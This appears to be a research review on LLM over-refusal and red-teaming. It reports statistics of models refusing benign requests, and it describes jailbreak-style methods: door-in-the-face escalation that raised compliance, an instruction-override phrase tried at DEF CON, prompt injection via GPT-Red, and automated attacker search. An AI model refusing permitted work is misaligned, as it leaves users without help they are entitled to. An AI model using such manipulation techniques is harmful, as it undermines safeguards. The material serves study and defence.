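A model may refuse to translate a threatening sentence more or less often than it refuses to judge the sentence's tone or label its parts of speech. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) put harmless, sensitive and harmful texts into twelve kinds of task and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The table lists the refusals they considered mistaken.

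| Task | Prompts | Mistaken refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 18 | 36.7% |
| Judging sentiment | 47 | 13 | 27.7% |
| Picking out keywords | 645 | 155 | 24.0% |
| Drafting a message | 186 | 12 | 6.5% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling the words | 186 | 1 | 0.5% |

With only 49 prompts, the true rate for translation could plausibly be between 25% and 51%, but even 25% is far above the rate for labelling parts of speech. The number of prompts varied between tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in the texts. The rest may be because translating a sentence requires the model to work with its meaning, while shuffling the words doesn't.

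The rates also depend on which refusals the researchers judged to be mistakes. Maskey and colleagues counted a refusal to translate as an error however harmful the sentence was. For message drafting, they classified another 59 refusals as correct because the message could repeat harmful content. But a translation also repeats the content, and a company's policy might treat the two tasks alike.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found a similar pattern across 16 open models. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, 5.6% of requests to rate its politeness, and 1.4% of requests to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The tasks used different texts, so this comparison also mixes the effects of task and content.

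Refusal directions can vary by task, which complicates the finding of a shared direction. Maskey and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each task in Llama-3.1-8B. The best single direction accounted for 80% of the variation among the directions for correct refusals, but only 47% for mistaken ones. Removing one shared direction from the hidden states cut correct refusals from 65% to 20% and mistaken ones from 55% to 25%, so it weakened the model's safety more than it reduced over-refusal. A correction fitted to each task eliminated mistaken refusals and left correct refusals at 30%.

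This contrast may be specific to Llama. The gap was 33 points in Llama (80% versus 47%), but only 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Gemma-3-4B. Zhang and colleagues also measured a different effect, that of adding a word to a prompt while keeping its task the same. Harm words could affect a model similarly across tasks even if its tendency to refuse varies between them.

### Earlier turns in the conversation

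All the experiments so far used single requests, but in a conversation the model also sees earlier turns. Jordan tested the effect of an earlier refusal using the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, in which the persuader makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller one.

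Jordan wrote 60 questions, with help from models, that each asked for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. Nine models received each smaller question ten times in each of four conditions:

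- as the first message in the conversation;
- after a neutral factual question about the same type of institution;
- after the larger version, which the models usually refused;
- after the larger version of an unrelated question.

A reply counted as compliance only if both of Jordan's judge models classified it that way. The table gives the compliance rates for the first three conditions.

| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After the larger version | Change from asking directly |
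|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

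The technique worked on four of the five Anthropic models. It had the opposite effect on the fifth, Haiku 4.5, and on the largest OpenAI and Google models. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Jordan selected questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused. This selection seems unlikely to explain that model's result, because the experiment measured the direct rates again and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started from a similar rate, moved in the opposite direction.

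The unrelated requests help explain the reversal. A refusal on another subject raised compliance only for Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, by 16.8 and 10.7 points, and clearly lowered it for five models. For all nine models, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher after the related request than after the unrelated one. Moving from a larger request to a smaller version of it therefore seems to raise compliance in every model, but the effect of the refusal itself varies. Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their previous reply. A model that declined to present a ranking as objective fact can still offer a tentative opinion without contradicting itself. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

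The neutral question lowered compliance for every model, by 17.8 points on average, even though it was harmless and the models were expected to answer it. A compliance rate measured in a fresh conversation may therefore be wrong for the same request later in a chat. If Jordan had used the neutral-question condition as the baseline for the larger-request condition, Opus 5's gain would have been 55 points instead of 36.5, and the overall conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models.

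These results come from one narrow type of question, and they did not carry over to requests from public test sets. Jordan tried the technique on requests that six of the models sometimes answered and sometimes refused. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of these requests asked for something the user could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas the 60 questions asked only for an opinion.

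To test whether this difference mattered, Jordan took 265 cases in which a model had refused such a request at least once, and had each request rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on all four tries. They would have been expected to answer about 29 that consistently if the rewriting had made no difference. So the models were refusing the kind of help requested rather than the topic.

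The rewritten requests ask for something different from the originals, so they are closer to contrast pairs and are useful for finding where a model's boundary lies within a topic. They are not evidence that models are inconsistent about wording. Rewording alone could account for some of the effect, because Jordan did not include a second rewrite that still asked for usable content. None of the requests came from the harmful test sets.

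### Language

A good translation changes every word of a request but keeps its meaning. Translation affects refusals most in languages with little training data. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reports results for four small open models on 100 prompts in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of the prompts in English and 7% in Somali. Gemma-2-9B had the smallest gap, refusing 100% in English and 60% in Somali.

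Newer commercial models can be far more consistent, at least in widely spoken languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in each of the nine language combinations, which included Spanish and Chinese but not Somali.

A model that misses sensitive wording in a language may also wrongly refuse fewer requests in that language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared neutral prompts about different groups of people in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. Language makes little difference for requests far from any boundary. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 (0.06%),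 while the older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, with its highest rates in Swahili and Zulu.

Averages across models can hide large differences within each model. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 768 requests in eight languages to 12 American and 12 Chinese models. Three quarters of the requests were for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion that would displace the user's boss. The rest were controls that shifted no power but that models might refuse for other reasons. Averaged over the models, refusal rates in the eight languages differed by at most 5 percentage points.

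Refusal rates varied much more by language within individual models. For each model, the researchers divided the odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) in the language with the most refusals by the odds in the language with the fewest. Depending on the type of request, this odds ratio was 1.5 to 2.0 times as large as chance would produce. But the languages with more refusals differed from model to model, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average. A company therefore can't use another model's results to tell which languages are a problem for its own. The researchers sent each request only once. They also used AI assistants, not people, to check the translations, so some of the differences may come from translation errors.

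The language of the instruction can affect refusals separately from the language of the text. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) changed only the language of the instructions given with court texts. Writing the instruction in the language of the source text, rather than that of the desired output, multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for a Llama model and 2.6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The pattern also varies with the task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked mostly older models to rewrite hateful text without the hate, and mistaken refusals were much more common in Spanish than in Chinese.

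### What users say about themselves

Several models are more likely to refuse a user who claims professional authority, even though users often explain who they are because they expect it to help. Some policies do make exceptions based on such information. Anthropic's exception for security testing, for instance, depends on who owns the system.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open models that a court could run on its own computers to keep case files private. They took 1,000 benign prompts from OR-Bench and added an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. Three of the four models refused significantly more often with either claim. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Apertus, refused more after a claim of legal authority than after an explicit instruction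 to ignore content restrictions. The fourth model, Qwen 3 8B, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a claim, and adding one changed that number little.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments, with and without the supreme-court claim. For Llama 3.1 8B, the claim raised the refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. For Apertus, a Swiss model, the rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing in any language, so not all small models have this problem.

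Campbell and colleagues found the same pattern in the cyber-defence competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorization or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have made these claims more often when their requests were sensitive, so the researchers also rewrote refused requests without the claims. The refusal rate for requests that had included a claim fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because the models would have answered some refused requests on a second try without any change.

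They also report that models refused 50.0% of requests that contained both a claim of authorization and a sensitive word. The other published rates imply that this figure covers only about ten requests, so it is weak evidence that the two effects reinforce each other. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which people often pretend to be authorized. This would fit the failure of Zhang and colleagues' authorization and professional words, but none of the three studies tested this explanation or the large commercial models of 2026, which may handle these claims better.

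Martorell and colleagues did test recent models, with users who said they were AI agents. They rewrote 696 of their requests so that an AI agent was asking for help instead of a person. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests about power and rose by a factor of 1.4 for the controls. To measure the direction of the change, they counted the requests that went from an answer to a refusal ($b$) and those that went from a refusal to an answer ($c$):

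$$\frac{b-c}{b+c}$$

This measure is 0 if the changes go both ways equally often and 1 if they all go towards refusal. For requests about power it was between 0.42 and 0.53, meaning 71% to 76% of the changes went towards refusing the agent. The rewriting sometimes had to alter other details to keep the story plausible, so the stated identity may not account for all of the tilt towards refusal. A policy might also reasonably require more caution about giving power to AI agents.

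Nationality had a much smaller effect. The researchers swapped the user's country with that of the person who would lose power, using pairs of countries on opposite sides of the US-China rivalry. Average refusal rates changed by at most 1.7 points. Both American and Chinese models were somewhat less willing to help Americans take power from others than to help others take it from Americans.

Some experiments assign an identity to the model instead of stating the user's. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told 16 open models to adopt one of 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, before classifying a text. When asked to rate offensiveness, Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of requests with a persona and almost none without one. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 14.7% with a Black persona and 4.2% with an able-bodied one. Most of these refusals came from older models. With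 personas, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness requests, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Gemma, however, refused more in its second generation than in its first. The researchers concluded that the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, and that earlier studies had probably overestimated the effect of personas by testing too few models and tasks.

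## Exercises in which people look for failures

The experiments described so far tested changes that a researcher had chosen in advance. In a red-teaming exercise with people, testers talk to the model, read each reply and decide what to try next, so they can find failures that nobody planned to look for. The researcher has less control over this kind of exercise. Testers differ in skill and interests, and two people who read the same conversation may disagree about whether the model did anything wrong.

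In most exercises, the organisers recruit testers and tell them what to look for. Each tester then holds a conversation with the model and rates whether the attempt succeeded. Other people review at least some of the conversations, because testers aren't neutral judges of their own success.

### Anthropic's exercise of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic with 324 US crowdworkers. The researchers recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Of the 115 testers who answered a survey, 82% were white and about two thirds had a college degree, roughly twice the share in the US population.

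The researchers gave testers open-ended instructions to "make the AI behave badly". They suggested a few topics and warned about upsetting material, but did not define harm. Before each conversation, the tester wrote a short description of the plan. At every turn the model offered two replies and the tester picked the more harmful one. This gave testers two chances per turn to catch a failure, and gave the researchers pairs of replies for training a scoring model that predicts how harmless people would find a reply. Conversations usually lasted up to four turns, after which the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

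Each tester talked to a randomly assigned model without knowing which one it was. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

- **Plain models** saw one example conversation, so that they would act as a chatbot.
- **Prompted models** learned from 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- **Rejection-sampling models** wrote 16 replies at each turn and displayed only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful.
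- **Human-feedback models** had further training that rewarded replies the scoring model rated highly.

The testers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. Nearly half of the attacks were on the largest prompted model, because the researchers needed those conversations to train the scoring model.

The best-known finding, that only the human-feedback models became harder to break as they grew, depends on the measure. When the scoring model rated the worst reply in each conversation, the human-feedback models improved steadily with size and the other types did not. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The human-feedback models had been trained to score well on the same kind of scoring model, so the scores may exaggerate their improvement.

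The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack successfully overall, although the largest human-feedback model matched them on harmlessness scores. Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection-sampling models often stayed harmless by being evasive, which the exercise did not penalise.

#### How far the reviewers agreed

For the second review, three reviewers rated the success of each of 1,000 attacks on the largest prompted and human-feedback models. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the tester and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester. The testers evidently saw their attacks somewhat differently from the reviewers, but the reviewers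 also often disagreed with each other.

#### What the testers tried

The researchers grouped the attacks in two ways. First, they used the largest prompted model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, plotted the lists on a two-dimensional map where similar conversations lie close together, and labelled the clusters by hand. Second, the reviewers gave each of their 1,000 conversations up to two of 20 topic tags. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Many attacks were tagged "Other", so a predefined list of topics would have missed them.

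Open instructions produced uneven coverage. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template and changed only a word or two, which was a quick way to earn more when they were paid per task. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models could write Python. Anthropic's own staff found a class of role-play attacks absent from the crowdworkers' data. In areas such as chemistry, the researchers could not be sure that the testers knew enough to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

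### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, three non-profit and community groups ran a much more public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied models. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model. Participants picked challenges from a game board. WRVO (2023) reported that they could earn 20 points for getting a model to produce political misinformation and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

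The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges and report that 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these as successes, and graders accepted 2,702, which is 15.5% of all conversations and 42.3% of submissions. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which doesn't match their counts. Because participants submitted only what they thought had worked, the acceptance rate is a poor measure of how often a model fails.

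Neither figure measures how often models violated a content policy, because many challenges tested accuracy. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives acceptance rates by challenge. Graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths and 61% for invented geography, but only 24% for claims that one group of people is less valuable than another and 20% for excuses for human rights violations.

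Most kinds of wording that worked were unremarkable. Questions built on a false premise often drew false answers, and requests for a story or a scripted role succeeded relatively often. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). The organisers' final report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that ordinary users could cause similar failures by accident, just by telling the model what they believe.

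Coverage was uneven here too, even with a set list of challenges. The challenge to extract a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations. The challenge closest to over-refusal, which asked participants to show a model treating similar questions about a majority and a minority group differently, drew 191, about 1% of all conversations. The results also can't be used to rank the developers, because the conversations carried no developer labels and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied complete products with extra safeguards.

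Later public exercises had a narrower focus. In late 2024, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

### Planning the coverage

DeepMind's STAR method assigns testers their targets instead of letting them choose. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tested it in January 2024 on one of the company's own models, with 225 testers and 8,360 conversations. A program wrote each tester's instructions by filling in a template with random values for up to five parameters:

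- the rule in the content policy that the tester should try to make the model break;
- how aggressively to try (low, medium or high);
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment;
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting;
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

Because the values are random, researchers can later compare failure rates across rules, uses or groups without running a new exercise. The limit is the number of conversations. If there are $N$ conversations and parameter $j$ has $k_j$ possible values, the average number of conversations for each combination is

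$$n=\frac{N}{k_1\times k_2\times\cdots\times k_m}$$

An exercise with 8 rules, 3 levels of aggression and 5 uses would have 120 combinations, so 8,360 conversations would give about 70 per combination. Adding 10 target groups would leave about 7, too few for a reliable failure rate. A tester can average over parameters that don't affect one another, but needs to plan a larger sample for those that do.

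In DeepMind's test, the model did not treat any one race or gender clearly worse than others, but it was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this.

#### Who judges the conversations

Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The annotators for medical rules were medical professionals, and those for attacks on a demographic group usually belonged to that group. For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues had outsiders rate some conversations. Members of the targeted group found a violation in 50% of the hate speech conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the rates were 44% and 41%, a gap that chance could explain.

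Matching annotators to groups did not remove disagreement. Overall agreement was 0.50 on a scale similar to kappa, about the same as in the Anthropic exercise. Annotators disagreed about whether a harmful stereotype in a fictional story broke the rule, and about whether to blame the model when a tester had pushed it into a bad reply. These disagreements come from gaps in the policy as much as from the rating, and adding annotators would not resolve them.

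#### Whether planning widened the search

To compare coverage, the researchers took similar-sized samples from STAR, the Anthropic exercise and DEF CON, added conversations that real users had flagged because the model behaved badly, and sorted them all into 20 clusters by subject. The table gives the share of each sample in five of the clusters.

| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
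|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Model evades or can't respond | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

STAR's testers tested the areas their instructions specified, but they did not cover a wider range than testers in the other two exercises. The three largest clusters held 56% of STAR's conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Planning let DeepMind choose where to concentrate, which is useful to a company with a particular policy to test.

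All three exercises largely missed what users complained about. Users flagged 168 conversations in which the model evaded the question or couldn't respond, while the three exercises together added only two to that cluster. Some of the flagged conversations probably involved technical faults or poor advice rather than the policy. But testers who are told to make a model misbehave have little reason to send it harmless requests, so they will rarely find over-refusal. A planned exercise could also assign over-refusal as a target.

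### How the instructions change the result

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which the instructions differ. Five concern the wording: how specific the target is, how long the text is, whether it gives examples, whether it defines harm, and what it forbids testers to do. The other eight concern the set-up: the testers' expertise, roles and incentives, the system they attack, the limits on time or attempts, the format of their reports, the method of judging, and whether they all work at the same time. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

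The researchers then ran simulations in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions written for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, for example, the broad version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the specific version added one way of causing it. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them automatically, then sent them to five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A judge model classified the 20,812 usable results.

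| Target in the instructions | Autonomy harm | Physical harm | Psychological harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Middling | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Very specific | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

Overall, very broad and very specific targets both led to more successes than moderately specific ones, but the gain from very specific targets came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell steadily as the target became more specific. One model, for example, firmly refused attacks that named a severe physical harm but let more of the broader ones through. Telling red-teamers to be either broad or specific would therefore be poor general advice.

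Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without. These effects are less certain than the effect of specificity because the researchers did not add or remove the examples and definitions themselves. Each of the five original texts already had or lacked them, so some other difference between the texts could be responsible. Short and long instructions led to more successes than medium ones, but this result is uncertain for the same reason.

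The simulated testers were models, so applying these results to people is an inference. It is plausible because psychologists have long known that the framing of a question changes people's answers, and the researchers found the same patterns when they used a stronger commercial model as the attacker. But Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal. If the attacking model is the one refusing, human testers would not show the effect.

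Definitions may be worth including even if testers succeed less often with them, because testers who map a policy boundary need to know what the policy forbids. A definition may also steer them away from attacks that succeed but break no rule, though the simulations did not measure this.

### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues made the charge of "security theater" in 2024, after examining 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's and DEF CON's. The purpose of an exercise was often vague. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and an outside team usually lacks the power to block one.

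Assigning rules, uses and groups to testers in advance partly answers the criticism, because readers can see which areas the testers tried and how often. Disclosing the testers' instructions also helps. In the 2026 simulations, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, not far below the factor of 1.31 for changing the target model. A report of few failures may therefore reflect how the organisers wrote the instructions, which readers can't judge unless the report includes or at least describes them.

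An exercise with perfect coverage and published instructions would still be theater if nobody had to act on the failures. The 2024 critique lists questions for organisers, including what level of risk they will accept, who will fix the problems and how they will check the fix. A company has to decide what level of risk it will accept before testing starts, because otherwise it can choose a level that suits the result.

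### What people find that automated search misses

People often find failures that fixed tests miss. In earlier fixed tests by Ganguli and colleagues, showing a model 14 examples of good behaviour made it less toxic, especially at the largest size. The same examples made no clear difference against human testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a contest with over 500 participants produced successful attacks in every scenario where a fixed set of attacks had produced none. These results don't show that people find more failures than an automated search, which can also adapt to the model's replies.

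The most direct comparison favours automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 security puzzles, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. Participants who used some automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The participants chose their own methods, so those who automated may also have been more skilled or persistent. On some puzzles that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who used automation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that manual testing is slow and expensive, and that human testers can be inconsistent and overlook some kinds of attack.

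A security puzzle has a definite solution that a program can check, but someone has to decide whether a reply breaks a content policy. Human knowledge seems to matter more for that decision. In the STAR exercise, members of a targeted group more often recognised violations that referred to the group indirectly or took the form of a flattering stereotype. An automated search whose judge misses such violations will record them as harmless. However, testers who belonged to the targeted group were not significantly better than outsiders at making the model fail.

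## Automated search for failures and refused topics

In an automated search, a language model takes over the human tester's job of deciding what to try next. Lin and colleagues describe these methods as a search through the range of possible requests. Most of them repeat the same loop:

1. An attacking model writes a batch of probes.
2. The target, which is the model under test, answers them.
3. A judge scores each answer.
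4. The scores determine what the attacking model writes next.

OpenAI's internal system GPT-Red drops the attacks that fail and pursues the ones that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). It looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page to take control of a model. The same method can look for breaches of a content policy.

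### An early search at DeepMind

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, ran the loop on a DeepMind chatbot built from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the probes, which were all questions that could open a conversation. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive replies, acted as the judge. The researchers compared four ways of writing the questions:

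- **Zero-shot generation** had Gopher continue a list of questions, with no examples to copy.
- **Few-shot generation** gave it five of those questions as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies.
- **Supervised learning** trained it further on the questions that had worked.
- **Reinforcement learning** let it write questions freely and adjusted it towards whatever the judge scored highly.

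Zero-shot generation produced 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew replies that the judge classified as offensive. With reinforcement learning, the rate passed 40% at the most aggressive setting, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacking model had converged on one successful pattern.

The less successful methods were more useful for finding different kinds of failure. Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 zero-shot failures into 100 clusters by vocabulary, which showed, for example, that the chatbot tended to accept a question's unethical premise. They also compared the questions with an earlier collection written by paid human testers. Of the 100 phrases that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in the human-written questions. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot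 questions.

A search can also suggest what to test. The researchers had Gopher write 10,000 group names and insert them into generated questions, instead of starting from a list of groups that the chatbot might insult. The chatbot was more offensive about majority groups, such as white men, than about many minorities. Testing only commonly targeted groups could easily have missed this. Some of the generated names, such as "Gnomes", were useless, so a person still had to review the results.

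### Defining the harm after seeing the replies

Perez and colleagues already had a judge when they began their search. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that such a search has limited value, because the company could use the same judge to filter the model's replies. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) answer in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that filtering takes a lot of computation, since the model may have to write several replies before one passes, and perhaps none will. Filters, including Anthropic's classifiers, also block some benign requests, so developers still have a reason to find failures and correct the model itself.

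In Casper and colleagues' alternative, which starts without a judge, the researchers first collect a varied sample of the model's outputs. People read the sample, decide which labels it needs and apply them. The researchers train a judge on the labeled sample and then train an attacking model.

They used this method to look for false statements by OpenAI's GPT-3. After reading the sample, they changed their definition of a failure by adding a third label, "neither", to true and false, because many statements were opinions or too vague to check. People labelled 20,000 statements, 60% as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. When the researchers trained an attacking model against a judge built from these labels, the share of GPT-3's statements that the judge classified as false rose from 30% to 74%.

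For comparison, they trained another attacking model against a judge built from an existing collection of true and false claims. The replies it elicited had no apparent tendency to be false, even though the judge labeled 95% of them false, a higher rate than in the earlier search. Many replies were toxic or described violence without claiming anything, and the judge had no label for such text.

The same judge supplied the rewards and produced the 74% figure, so that figure isn't an independent measure either. In a validation set, the judge had correctly labelled only 44% of the false statements. Better evidence for the method is that its attacking model steered GPT-3 towards political claims of the kind common in misinformation, even though very few of the labelled statements were about politics.

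### Why a search repeats one failure

Suppose an attacking model knows two probes, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 80% of the time. If it sends the first with probability $q$ and the second otherwise, its expected success rate is

$$0.9q+0.8(1-q)=0.8+0.1q$$

When one of two probes works better than the other, a model searching for failures succeeds most often by using only the better one. Training for success alone therefore teaches the model to abandon the second probe, even though a developer would want to know about both. If the two probes worked equally well, the model would still gain nothing by using both. Hong and colleagues give this as the main reason such searches settle on a few probes.

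An attacking model may repeat a probe that doesn't work. When Casper and colleagues removed the reward for variety from a search for toxic text, the attacking model wrote little except the words "would" and "you" and drew no toxic replies. In the search for false statements, also without that reward, it wrote the same probe in 61 of 100 samples.

Newer models still do this. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attacking models on success alone while also training the target to resist them. At each checkpoint, the attacking model wrote eight probes for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured the average distance in meaning between probes for the same request, $d_b$, and compared it with the distance before training:

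$$\text{retention}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{after})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{before})}$$

In three runs, the attacking models kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, while their success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, variety first increased to as much as 1.66 times its starting level, so a short trial could have missed the decline. Tava looked at intermediate results before deciding when to stop, which makes the error margins less reliable, but the three runs ended with similar levels of variety.

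*AutoPI* (2026) reports that GPT-Red also fell back on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defending model.

### Rewards for novelty

The simplest correction is to pay the attacking model for trying something new. Leaving out some terms that keep the text natural and the model's choices varied, Hong and colleagues' reward for a probe $x$ with answer $y$ is

$$R(y)+\lambda B(x)$$

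$R(y)$ is the judge's score, $B(x)$ falls as the probe becomes more similar to earlier ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much novelty counts. In the example above, if repeated use lowered the first probe's novelty reward by 0.2, its total would drop from 0.9 to 0.7 and the second probe would become the better choice. Hong and colleagues measured similarity by shared word sequences and by meaning. In their tests, the search found at least as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, with more varied probes. Making the attacking model's choices more random, without comparing its probes with earlier ones, hardly helped.

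But a probe can use new words and a new subject while repeating an old tactic. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried Hong and colleagues' method at OpenAI and thought its probes looked much alike to a human reader, regardless of their similarity scores. In their own method, one model writes a long list of goals, each naming something the target should not produce. The attacking model then makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward if an attempt differs in style from its earlier ones.

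To compare style, they represent each probe as a vector and subtract the part that reflects its goal. Suppose a vector's first number represents the goal and the other two represent style. Two probes at (3, 1, 0) and (−3, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem very different. Without the first number, both are (1, 0) and their similarity is 1, meaning that the style hasn't changed at all. If $s(p)$ is the vector that remains for probe $p$, the reward for attempt $T$ is

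$$R_{\text{style}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}\big(s(p_t),s(p_T)\big)$$

The method multiplies the score for variety by the reward for success, so an attempt that does badly on either earns little. It also had to penalise length, because the attacking model learned to look more varied by adding irrelevant text.

The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Variety is 0 when all the probes are alike.

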